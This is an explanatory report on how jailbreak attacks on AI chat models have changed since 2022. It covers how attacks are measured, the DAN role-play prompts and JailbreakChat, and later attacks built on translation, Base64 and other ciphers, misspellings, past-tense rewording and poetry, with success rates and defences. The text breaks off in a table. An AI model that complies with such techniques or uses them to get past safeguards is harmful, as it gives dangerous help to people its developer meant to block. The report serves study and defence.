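# How jailbreak attacks on AI models have changed since 2022, and what the changes predict

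## What a jailbreak is and how attacks and defences are measured

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or code for breaking into a company's network. The word comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, covers two routes: writing prompts to the model, and altering the model's parameters or safety mechanisms. Prompting has drawn most of the attention because anyone with a chat window can try it. People began trading jailbreak prompts online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have been blocking them ever since. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had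 put export controls on two of the company's Claude models after learning of a single reported jailbreak.

### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage nothing makes it refuse, so it continues a question about poisons the way similar text tends to continue. Refusal comes from a later round of training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces such replies more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Refusal training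 is the part of this later round that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.

The model learns a habit by generalising from examples, so the habit holds less well for requests that don't resemble them. It also often conflicts with another trained habit, following the user's instructions. Peng and colleagues trace jailbreaks largely to this habit of following instructions.

Developers therefore surround the model with further safeguards, which are any measures against misuse. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, offline monitoring and classifiers on top of safety training. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage version. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by checking the model's internal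 activity, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. Monitoring is slower, because staff or software search past use for patterns of abuse before the company can close the accounts responsible.

Classifiers are easier to update than refusal training, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest attacks, while a developer can retrain a small detector every week. The layers also fail separately. When a researcher reported getting forbidden answers out of Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the safeguards outside it. Any claim of a jailbreak should therefore specify whether the attack beat the model alone or the whole system. With an open-weight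 model, one whose parameters anyone can download, this distinction disappears because the developer can no longer patch or monitor downloaded copies.

A defence also has to leave harmless requests alone. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. A block rate means very little without a false-positive rate, because a developer can nearly always stop more attacks by accepting more false positives. Anthropic did so openly with Fable 5, setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. The trade-off can be severe. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a crude phrase-list filter on the output of six hosted models. Average attack success fell from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions also fell, by 60.6 percentage points.

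### Exploits, payloads and universal jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues divide a malicious prompt into a payload, which is the harmful question or instruction, and an exploit, which is the text around it that gets the model to answer. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected exploits with a blank for the payload, and its users voted on which ones worked. People who couldn't write exploits themselves could copy the top-voted one and fill in the blank.

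That reuse makes an exploit dangerous. One bad answer may embarrass a company, but building a weapon or breaking into a network takes a long series of questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on red-teaming at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies says the worry is a recipe that consistently gets accurate harmful information out of a model. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do.) A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for one. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) from the research group FAR.AI, sets the threshold for "most" at 75% of the 72 requests in each of its domains. The threshold is a convention, but moving it anywhere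 between 60% and 90% did not change the report's ranking of models.

The emphasis on universal jailbreaks seems less justified for attackers with skill and time, who could do just as well by writing a new narrow jailbreak for every question. Everyone else is limited by the supply of ready-made exploits.

Defenders can also separate the two parts to test whether a prompt contains a working exploit. Piet and colleagues cut the payload out of a suspicious prompt, attach what remains to other harmful questions, and check whether a model answers them. If it does, the remainder is a working exploit. The method caught some attacks of a kind their trained detector had missed.

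Exploits that use the same weakness form an attack family, such as role-play or translation. Families outlast individual prompts. Timm and colleagues expect copied public prompts to work poorly because developers patch the exact wording, so they rebuilt the mechanisms in new words. The boundaries between families are blurry. Peng and colleagues sort attacks into six families, while Hong and colleagues give a single attack several labels. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks that combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, many of which would belong to three or four families.

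Prompt injection uses some of the same tricks as jailbreaking but is a different problem. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while the attacker in a prompt injection is a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model follows those instructions, often at the user's expense. Hong and colleagues attribute this to models having no reliable way to separate trusted commands from untrusted ones. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two attacks (Peng and colleagues list prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking), but the difference matters for defence. Closing the user's account stops a jailbreaker but not a prompt injector, because the account used in a prompt injection belongs to the victim.

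### Four measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack obtains the blocked help. The two versions can differ widely because models answer with some randomness and an attacker can ask again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this probability is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. The number of attempts is therefore a second measure, and it matters most where the developer watches for repeated attempts.

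The third measure is expert hours, the time a red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. It also varies by subject, and for the same model it was about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

The fourth is the money an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak that works. Timm and colleagues model an attacker who works through a pool of candidate exploits in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests before trusting them. The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates tried before one works. A correction raises the cost when the successful exploits are near-copies of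 one idea, because the attacker then has only one working idea to find. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the team reports a lower bound on the cost.

These dollar figures cover only queries. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, and any search that adjusts to the target's replies. These omissions matter in practice. The FAR.AI test found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

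A hypothetical case shows how much results can differ between measures. A chatbot is tested on 100 harmful requests in one domain, all equally hard. A known exploit works on 2% of attempts, which are independent and cost one cent each. Separately, a red team needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

| Measure | Result | The system looks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one attempt per request | 2% | strong |
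| Number of attempts | 50 per answer on average; 87 of the 100 requests give way within 100 tries | weak |
| Dollars | about $0.50 per answer | weak |
| Expert hours | 40 for a universal jailbreak | strong |

Which row matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants one answer pays fifty cents. One who needs thirty makes about 1,500 attempts, of which about 1,470 fail. The attempts cost only $15, but if the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker needs more than 70 accounts. Real results show the same contrast between a large number of attempts and a low cost. UK AISI ran an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

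A reader also cannot convert one row into another. Suppose half the requests in the example succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The one-attempt success rate is still 2%, but now only 49 requests succeed within 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Making its sampling more random mostly left the one-attempt rate at about 20%, but spread the successes over more requests, so the rate over 49 attempts rose.

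### Why success rates from different years do not compare

A new attack can appear better than an old one only because it was allowed more attempts. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their new attack on Llama 2 and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined this comparison, in which the new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per request and the old one on a single answer. They also repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got an 83% success rate. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different grader.

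The questions differ too. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in that earlier comparison asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A test set like that yields high success rates against any model, with or without an attack.

The measured success rate also depends on the grader, which is now usually another AI model. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the grader catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. A grader that is right on 80% of answers from each of two systems can still produce different rates for them, even if attacks succeed half the time on both. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures on one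 system, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. Hong and colleagues found a much larger gap in practice when they had one grader mark the same saved answers twice, changing only whether it saw the attack prompt or the original harmful question. It marked 83–94% of the answers as harmful when it saw the attack prompt and 3–18% when it saw the original question.

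An attack may work better on a stronger model. One that disguises a request in code or scrambled text, for example, fails if the model cannot work out what the request says. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to only 24.8% on average once attacks had rewritten them. A low success rate against a weak model may therefore come from the model's incompetence. Defences can become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and did not update it. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because the attacks had changed. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so attackers who adapted to it would presumably have evaded it more often.

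Finally, an answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Earlier researchers called the loss of quality under attack the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its performance on average, while the best jailbreaks on the most capable models caused almost no loss. Old success rates were measured on weak models, so they probably overstate how much help attackers got. Timm and colleagues partly address this by counting a success only when an answer complies, stays on the question and contains at least half the harmful content on a prepared list, though their grader does not check whether that content is correct. Compared with human labels, the grader counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6%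 of real successes, so their totals are more likely too low than too high.

### What a checkable forecast has to specify

Davies expects attacks to grow more complex wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying. That is sensible, but nobody could score it because it has no date, system or threshold. Other forecasts are too safe to be useful. Davies's team had broken every model it tested, so "someone will jailbreak next year's models" is close to certain and doesn't help a developer decide where to put effort.

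A checkable forecast names the attack family, the systems it will work against, the date, and the success rate or cost it will reach. It also needs the details that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for with any success rate: a definition of success, the set of requests the rate represents, the conditions of the attack, and the rule for turning many attempts into one verdict. An invented example is that by 31 December 2027, a published attack that delivers the request as speech will work against the newest hosted models of at least two named developers. The attack would count as working if a named grader found that it obtained the blocked help on at least 75% of a fixed set of chemical-weapons requests, within ten attempts each and for under $1,000 in total.

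Defence lag is the time from an attack's first publication to a defence that stops it. A forecaster predicting it should specify whether "stops" means blocking the published prompt, which often happens quickly, or blocking the whole family of attacks, which may never happen. The forecaster also has to settle in advance who decides whether an attack that mixes role-play, translation and a fake document belongs to that family. Timm and colleagues gave the full details of their working jailbreaks only to developers, governments and vetted researchers. For attacks kept secret in this way, the forecaster should name in advance the organisation whose published result will settle the forecast.

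## December 2022 to mid-2023: role-play prompts passed between users

ChatGPT's users began testing its refusals within days of its release on 30 November 2022. By 4 December, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) had described a game of getting the chatbot to suggest crimes. Many players turned to role-play. Vice reported one early method in which ChatGPT acted as a superintelligent AI advising a villain.

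One character, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), caught on. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a December 2022 Reddit post by a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. His prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be a different AI with no rules. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. Walker said he meant DAN to be neutral rather than evil, and thought ChatGPT's restrictions also blocked material they shouldn't. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user and dates the first DAN instructions to 15 December.

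Within days, ChatGPT began refusing some questions even in character, including ones about covid-19. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results under version numbers. DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December, and DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023. By February, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which a user posted on 4 February, added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal and would "die" when it ran out. Three days later, users posted DAN 6.0 and a variant called SAM, for "Simple DAN". Vice reported that OpenAI seemed to have added more filters by then. When its reporter tried DAN, ChatGPT took on the character but still refused the requests.

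OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, so nobody outside the company knows what it changed in those weeks. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating the model weekly, which means it could have patched prompts quickly. But ChatGPT's answers also vary between attempts, so a user whose prompt failed had no good way to tell whether OpenAI had patched it or it had failed by chance.

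### Why a persona worked

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the success of these prompts to competing objectives, an explanation that later surveys still cite. A persona prompt puts a model's training to predict text and follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. Most of the prompt is a set of harmless-looking rules for playing a character, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. DAN contained many such rules and also told ChatGPT to label its answers with the character's name. Once an answer has begun in the voice of someone who refuses nothing, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

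The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, using attacks simpler than DAN. In one, they told the model how to begin its reply. In another, they told it not to use the usual wording of a refusal. When they changed the opening to a plain "Hello!", or reversed the rules about wording, the harmful answers disappeared. The attacks therefore depended on what the instructions said, and a long or strange prompt wasn't enough.

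The maker of DAN 5.0 thought the token game worked by frightening ChatGPT. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told The Washington Post that the model was instead producing a plausible reply to a threat, which is to act afraid and comply.

The competing-objectives explanation also predicts that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites recent evidence that some jailbreaks weaken the internal signal for refusal but not the one for harmfulness, and that models in role-play sometimes comply even when their written reasoning acknowledges the risk.

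### JailbreakChat and the prompt collectors

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started JailbreakChat in early 2023. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that he filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. According to Piet and colleagues, users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking. On 9 June 2023, the top prompt told ChatGPT it was running in a "Developer Mode".

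OpenAI could also read the list. Its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. He added that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weak spots.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) classified 78 prompts from the site and found that 76 used some form of pretending, which changed the setting of the conversation, usually by giving ChatGPT a role. Most of the 76 used no other technique. The researchers thought pretending was common because it was easy. Anyone can invent a character, whereas a trick that relies on translation requires knowing two languages.

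*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of the period. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts (about 9%) as jailbreaks. Users had tagged most of these "jailbreak" or something similar when they posted them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

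That total includes many prompts that users called jailbreaks but that were not reusable exploits. Piet and colleagues relabelled 2,674 jailbreak entries from the project's dataset and judged only 938 to be universal. More than a thousand of the others were single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content.

Most contributors were amateurs. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak, and 79% had done so only once. Only 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days. The busiest, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days, and its owner quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to work on GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

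Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. Until August 2023, those two platforms supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75%, as users began to publish a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service. Some Discord users, however, asked members not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 to reach Reddit, so a developer who watched only public pages would have learned of them months late.

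### How well the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into groups with similar wording and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They tried each of the 55 on 390 forbidden questions, five times per question. On GPT-3.5 the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The averages overstate how much the jailbreaks helped, because GPT-3.5 already answered 41% of the questions without one. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying, and jailbreaks slightly lowered that rate. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% when asked plainly, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

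Users also seem to have overrated elaborate prompts. The typical jailbreak was one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks grew longer during the year, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions. Yet length had no statistically significant relation to success.

The earliest of the five best prompts had been online for more than 240 days, but that doesn't show that it worked throughout. Tests on successive versions of the models give better evidence of how long it worked.

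### What OpenAI changed and how long it held

OpenAI told Metz that it would warn, suspend or even ban people who kept sending prompts that broke its rules. It also said that GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, had stronger restrictions, and an "evil confidant" persona that had worked on the older model succeeded only occasionally on the new one. The improvement across many prompts was smaller. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the 78 JailbreakChat prompts succeeded on about 83% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and 66% against GPT-4. (These figures leave out two categories of question, on political campaigning and government decisions, that neither model restricted.)

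OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available to developers, so researchers could run the same prompts against each version. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) combined 100 sensitive questions with the prompt that had the most votes on JailbreakChat. The prompt cast the model as an amoral adviser. Their results are in the first two rows of the table below. The next two rows come from Shen and colleagues, and the last from *All in How You Ask for It* (2024).

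| Prompts tested | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted JailbreakChat persona | GPT-4 | 78% | 31% | not tested |
| Top-voted JailbreakChat persona | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% | not tested |
| 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups, average | GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of those 55 | GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| A separate set of hand-written jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |

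The GPT-4 figure fell by more than half in three months, but better safety training may not be the only reason. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had also become worse at following ordinary instructions. It followed a request not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model on 74% of sensitive questions in March, but on only 19% in June. A jailbreak that works by giving instructions would presumably become less effective for the same reason.

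The popular prompts remained almost as effective on GPT-3.5 until some time between June and November 2023, close to a year after the first DAN post. The size of the drop on the November version is uncertain. Shen and colleagues measured a collapse on that version, while *All in How You Ask for It*, which used different prompts, measured a steady decline. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) later retested attacks every two weeks and found that most became less effective on GPT-3.5, while results on GPT-4 were more stable.

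The November version appears to have blocked prompts by their wording, regardless of the question attached. When Shen and colleagues added "what is 1 + 1" to prompts that had stopped working, it refused to answer that too. The block was therefore easy to get around by changing the wording. Random misspellings in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate.

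The DAN series shows the users' side of the same contest. In spring 2023, Liu and colleagues tried four versions 200 times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0, which they date to 6 March, all 200 times. A quarter of the attempts used unrestricted questions, which every prompt in the study got answered. On the restricted questions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts, or 29%. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had learned to block the older versions. That is plausible, but nobody had run the same test on DAN 5.0 in February, and it may have been a weaker prompt from the start. The result for DAN 9.0 is clearer, since it still worked every time weeks after its release.

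Filtering the answers helped only modestly on average. OpenAI already offered developers a separate moderation filter. When Shen and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5's answers, it cut the most effective prompt's success rate by 43 percentage points but the average rate by only 9. Filters from Together and Nvidia cut the average by 3 points or less.

Anthropic's Claude v1.3, from April 2023, resisted the role-play prompts on JailbreakChat but also refused harmless role-play, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Jailbreaks and harmless role-play are hard to separate. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, in which users also ask the model to play someone else.

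### Role-play in 2025 and 2026

DAN has since become a standard test. *Objective Matters* (2026) includes it among five low-effort attacks used to check whether further training has weakened a model's refusals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) calls it an older technique and pairs it with a newer one from 2025. People without special training still use role-play. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack a small Italian model. Their classification of attacks, built partly from the results, lists role-play among the most used approaches. Results from a model that small are weak evidence of how well such attacks work on the leading systems.

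Experts appear to rely on role-play less. Of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of them from experienced red-teamers, 19 disguise the request with a cipher. Role-play is one of several techniques among the other nine, and some of the 28 combine several methods. Researchers selected these attacks, so they can't be compared fairly with JailbreakChat, where 76 of 78 prompts used role-play, but role-play is plainly no longer used in nearly every attack. It may still be useful in combination with other techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because safety training never covered the combination.

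Personas also remain hard to defend against. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens the refusal signal inside a model as it runs. In one comparison, persona attacks still succeeded 38.0% of the time under this defence. Suppressing the persona signal as well lowered the rate to 17.5%, while suppressing the persona signal alone left it at 79.5%. The combined defence addresses a problem in models built differently from the transformers behind most chatbots. It may not work as well in transformers, because the persona and refusal signals pointed in similar directions in the two that were measured.

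A role can affect how easily a model is jailbroken even when the role isn't the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) put models into 15 roles taken from prompts that users had shared, then attacked them. The success rate was 14% with no role and ranged from about 4% to 64% depending on the role. In further tests, the same role made some models easier to jailbreak and others harder, depending on the attack, so a developer can't solve the problem by banning a list of risky roles.

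## 2023 to 2026: attacks move to languages, codes and styles that safety training missed

*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, July 2023) described two causes of failure in safety training. One was competing objectives, the conflict that made personas work. The other was mismatched generalisation. The examples that teach a model to refuse cover a much narrower range than the text it first learned from, so it can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

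The clearest example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits. Large models learn to read it from web text during training, but their developers had probably never trained them to refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues tested a Base64 attack on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoding, and 91% of its replies were confused or off topic.

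The researchers predicted from these two causes that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model with the same training goals has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with size, because every new ability creates new forms of request for refusal training to cover. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but the researchers suggested that GPT-5 might. They also expected weak filters to fail, since a filter that cannot decode a request cannot recognise it as harmful. They argued that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

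"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) expressed doubt that developers could catch up by training against one attack at a time. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. The most effective attacks combined several simple ones, and the best combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests.

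The evidence for the two causes was indirect, because the researchers couldn't inspect the training data for GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were poorly understood. The predictions also had no dates or success rates, so they are hard to score as forecasts. They did suggest that new attacks might use anything a model understood but its developer's safety staff were unlikely to have covered.

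### Translation

Translation was an obvious attack to try, since most safety training was in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. It answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The rates were lower in Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%), where about two-thirds of the replies were unclear, often because GPT-4 just identified the language or translated the request. None of the better-resourced languages had a success rate above 15%. The attack therefore worked best in languages that GPT-4 knew well enough to use but that its safety training had probably neglected.

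The paper's main result is a 79% success rate, but a request counted as answered if any of the four low-resource languages worked, which allowed four attempts. With one attempt per request, the top-voted persona from JailbreakChat succeeded 56% of the time, slightly more often than Zulu, and its answers were more detailed. Translation was worrying mainly because it was easy. It required no jailbreak prompt, and Google charged two US cents per 1,000 characters.

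In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a smaller gap. For its test, MultiJail, native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The researchers grouped the languages by resource level, meaning their share of a large collection of web pages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, the rates were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%.

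Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their choice of languages. Both tried Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and got success rates of about 13%, but Yong and colleagues classed it as medium-resource and Deng and colleagues as low-resource. "Low-resource" has no fixed meaning in this literature, so a result for Bengali or Swahili is weak evidence about Hmong.

Deng and colleagues also attached the JailbreakChat persona, in English, to the translated requests. GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 41%, compared with 28% when the requests were also in English. An attacker could therefore gain by exploiting both causes of failure at once. When they translated the persona as well, ChatGPT's rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the persona's instructions.

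### Ciphers, images and speech

Ciphers gave the strongest early evidence that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used several codes to talk to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 11 harmful subjects. With the most effective code for English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's replies made sense 86% of the time in Morse code and 94% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-3.5 produced no sensible replies in either, in samples of 50. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a different shift, so when a prompt explained the cipher, GPT-4 was already close to the ability that Wei and colleagues thought might arrive with GPT-5.

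Part of the effect came from the rest of the prompt, which gave GPT-4 a role and a few examples of unsafe answers. When the researchers kept both but wrote everything in ordinary language, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of English requests about crime. The two best real ciphers reached 68.3% and 73.4% on the same requests, while the examples without the role reached only 1%. Later attackers had much more success with examples alone by supplying many more of them. The role seems to have mattered a great deal here, so these results are partly a case of competing objectives.

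OpenAI appears to have blocked at least one encoding quickly. When Yong and colleagues tried the Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it succeeded on 0.19% of requests. Wei and colleagues had told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so the company may have had a fix by the time the paper came out. The two studies used different requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But Yuan and colleagues got their 72.1% from the same June version, which suggests that blocking one encoding did little to stop others. In 2026, most of the attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* still used a cipher.

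*ArtPrompt* (2024) describes an attack that replaces sensitive words with pictures made of keyboard characters, which removes the words that would normally trigger a refusal. Models are bad at reading these pictures but can often guess the words from the rest of the prompt, so the attack can work even when a model misreads a picture.

Safety training has more forms of input to cover when a model accepts images or speech. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, attributes attacks on these models to the same two causes. A model that refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request in a photograph or a recording. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites some recent evidence for images from KSAFE-MM, a Korean benchmark. Requests tied to Korean culture succeeded more often than generic ones, especially when they relied on an image.

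### Past tense and verse

Attacks can also work in plain English, without unusual inputs such as Zulu or Morse code. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests, but 57% of the reworded ones on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts (65% according to a different grader). Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% within 20 attempts.

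Questions about the future worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. The researchers suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. If the second explanation is right, the error is partly understandable, since many questions about how people once did something are legitimate.

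The results for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, favour the second explanation. In the summary of its reasoning, the model often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but then answered it as history, usually in less detail. This doesn't fit mismatched generalisation neatly, because the model had recognised the danger. The filter OpenAI placed in front of its o1 models had a simpler gap in coverage, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

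Poetry took longer to attract attention. In *Jailbroken*, an attack based on poems was among the weaker ones, succeeding 12% of the time on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that 20 handwritten poems, tried on 25 models, got unsafe answers 62% of the time. Because 20 hand-picked poems are a small sample, the team also had a model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse, which raised their average success rate from 8% to 43%.

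The increases behind these averages varied widely between developers. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. The attack was therefore far from universal, despite the paper's title.

Within some model families, the larger models were easier to jailbreak. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the converted poems, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. The researchers suggest that small models may not understand the metaphors, much as GPT-3.5 could not read Base64. This pattern fits the prediction that scale alone would not help, but results varied much more between developers than between model sizes. Developers can evidently make a large model resist attacks written as poems. The study doesn't show how OpenAI and Anthropic did so, or which feature of the poems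 made the other models fail.

### The language gap in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, the gap between English and low-resource languages had almost disappeared in many leading models, at least for the larger of those languages. Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the gap for each model.

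| Model | Access | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
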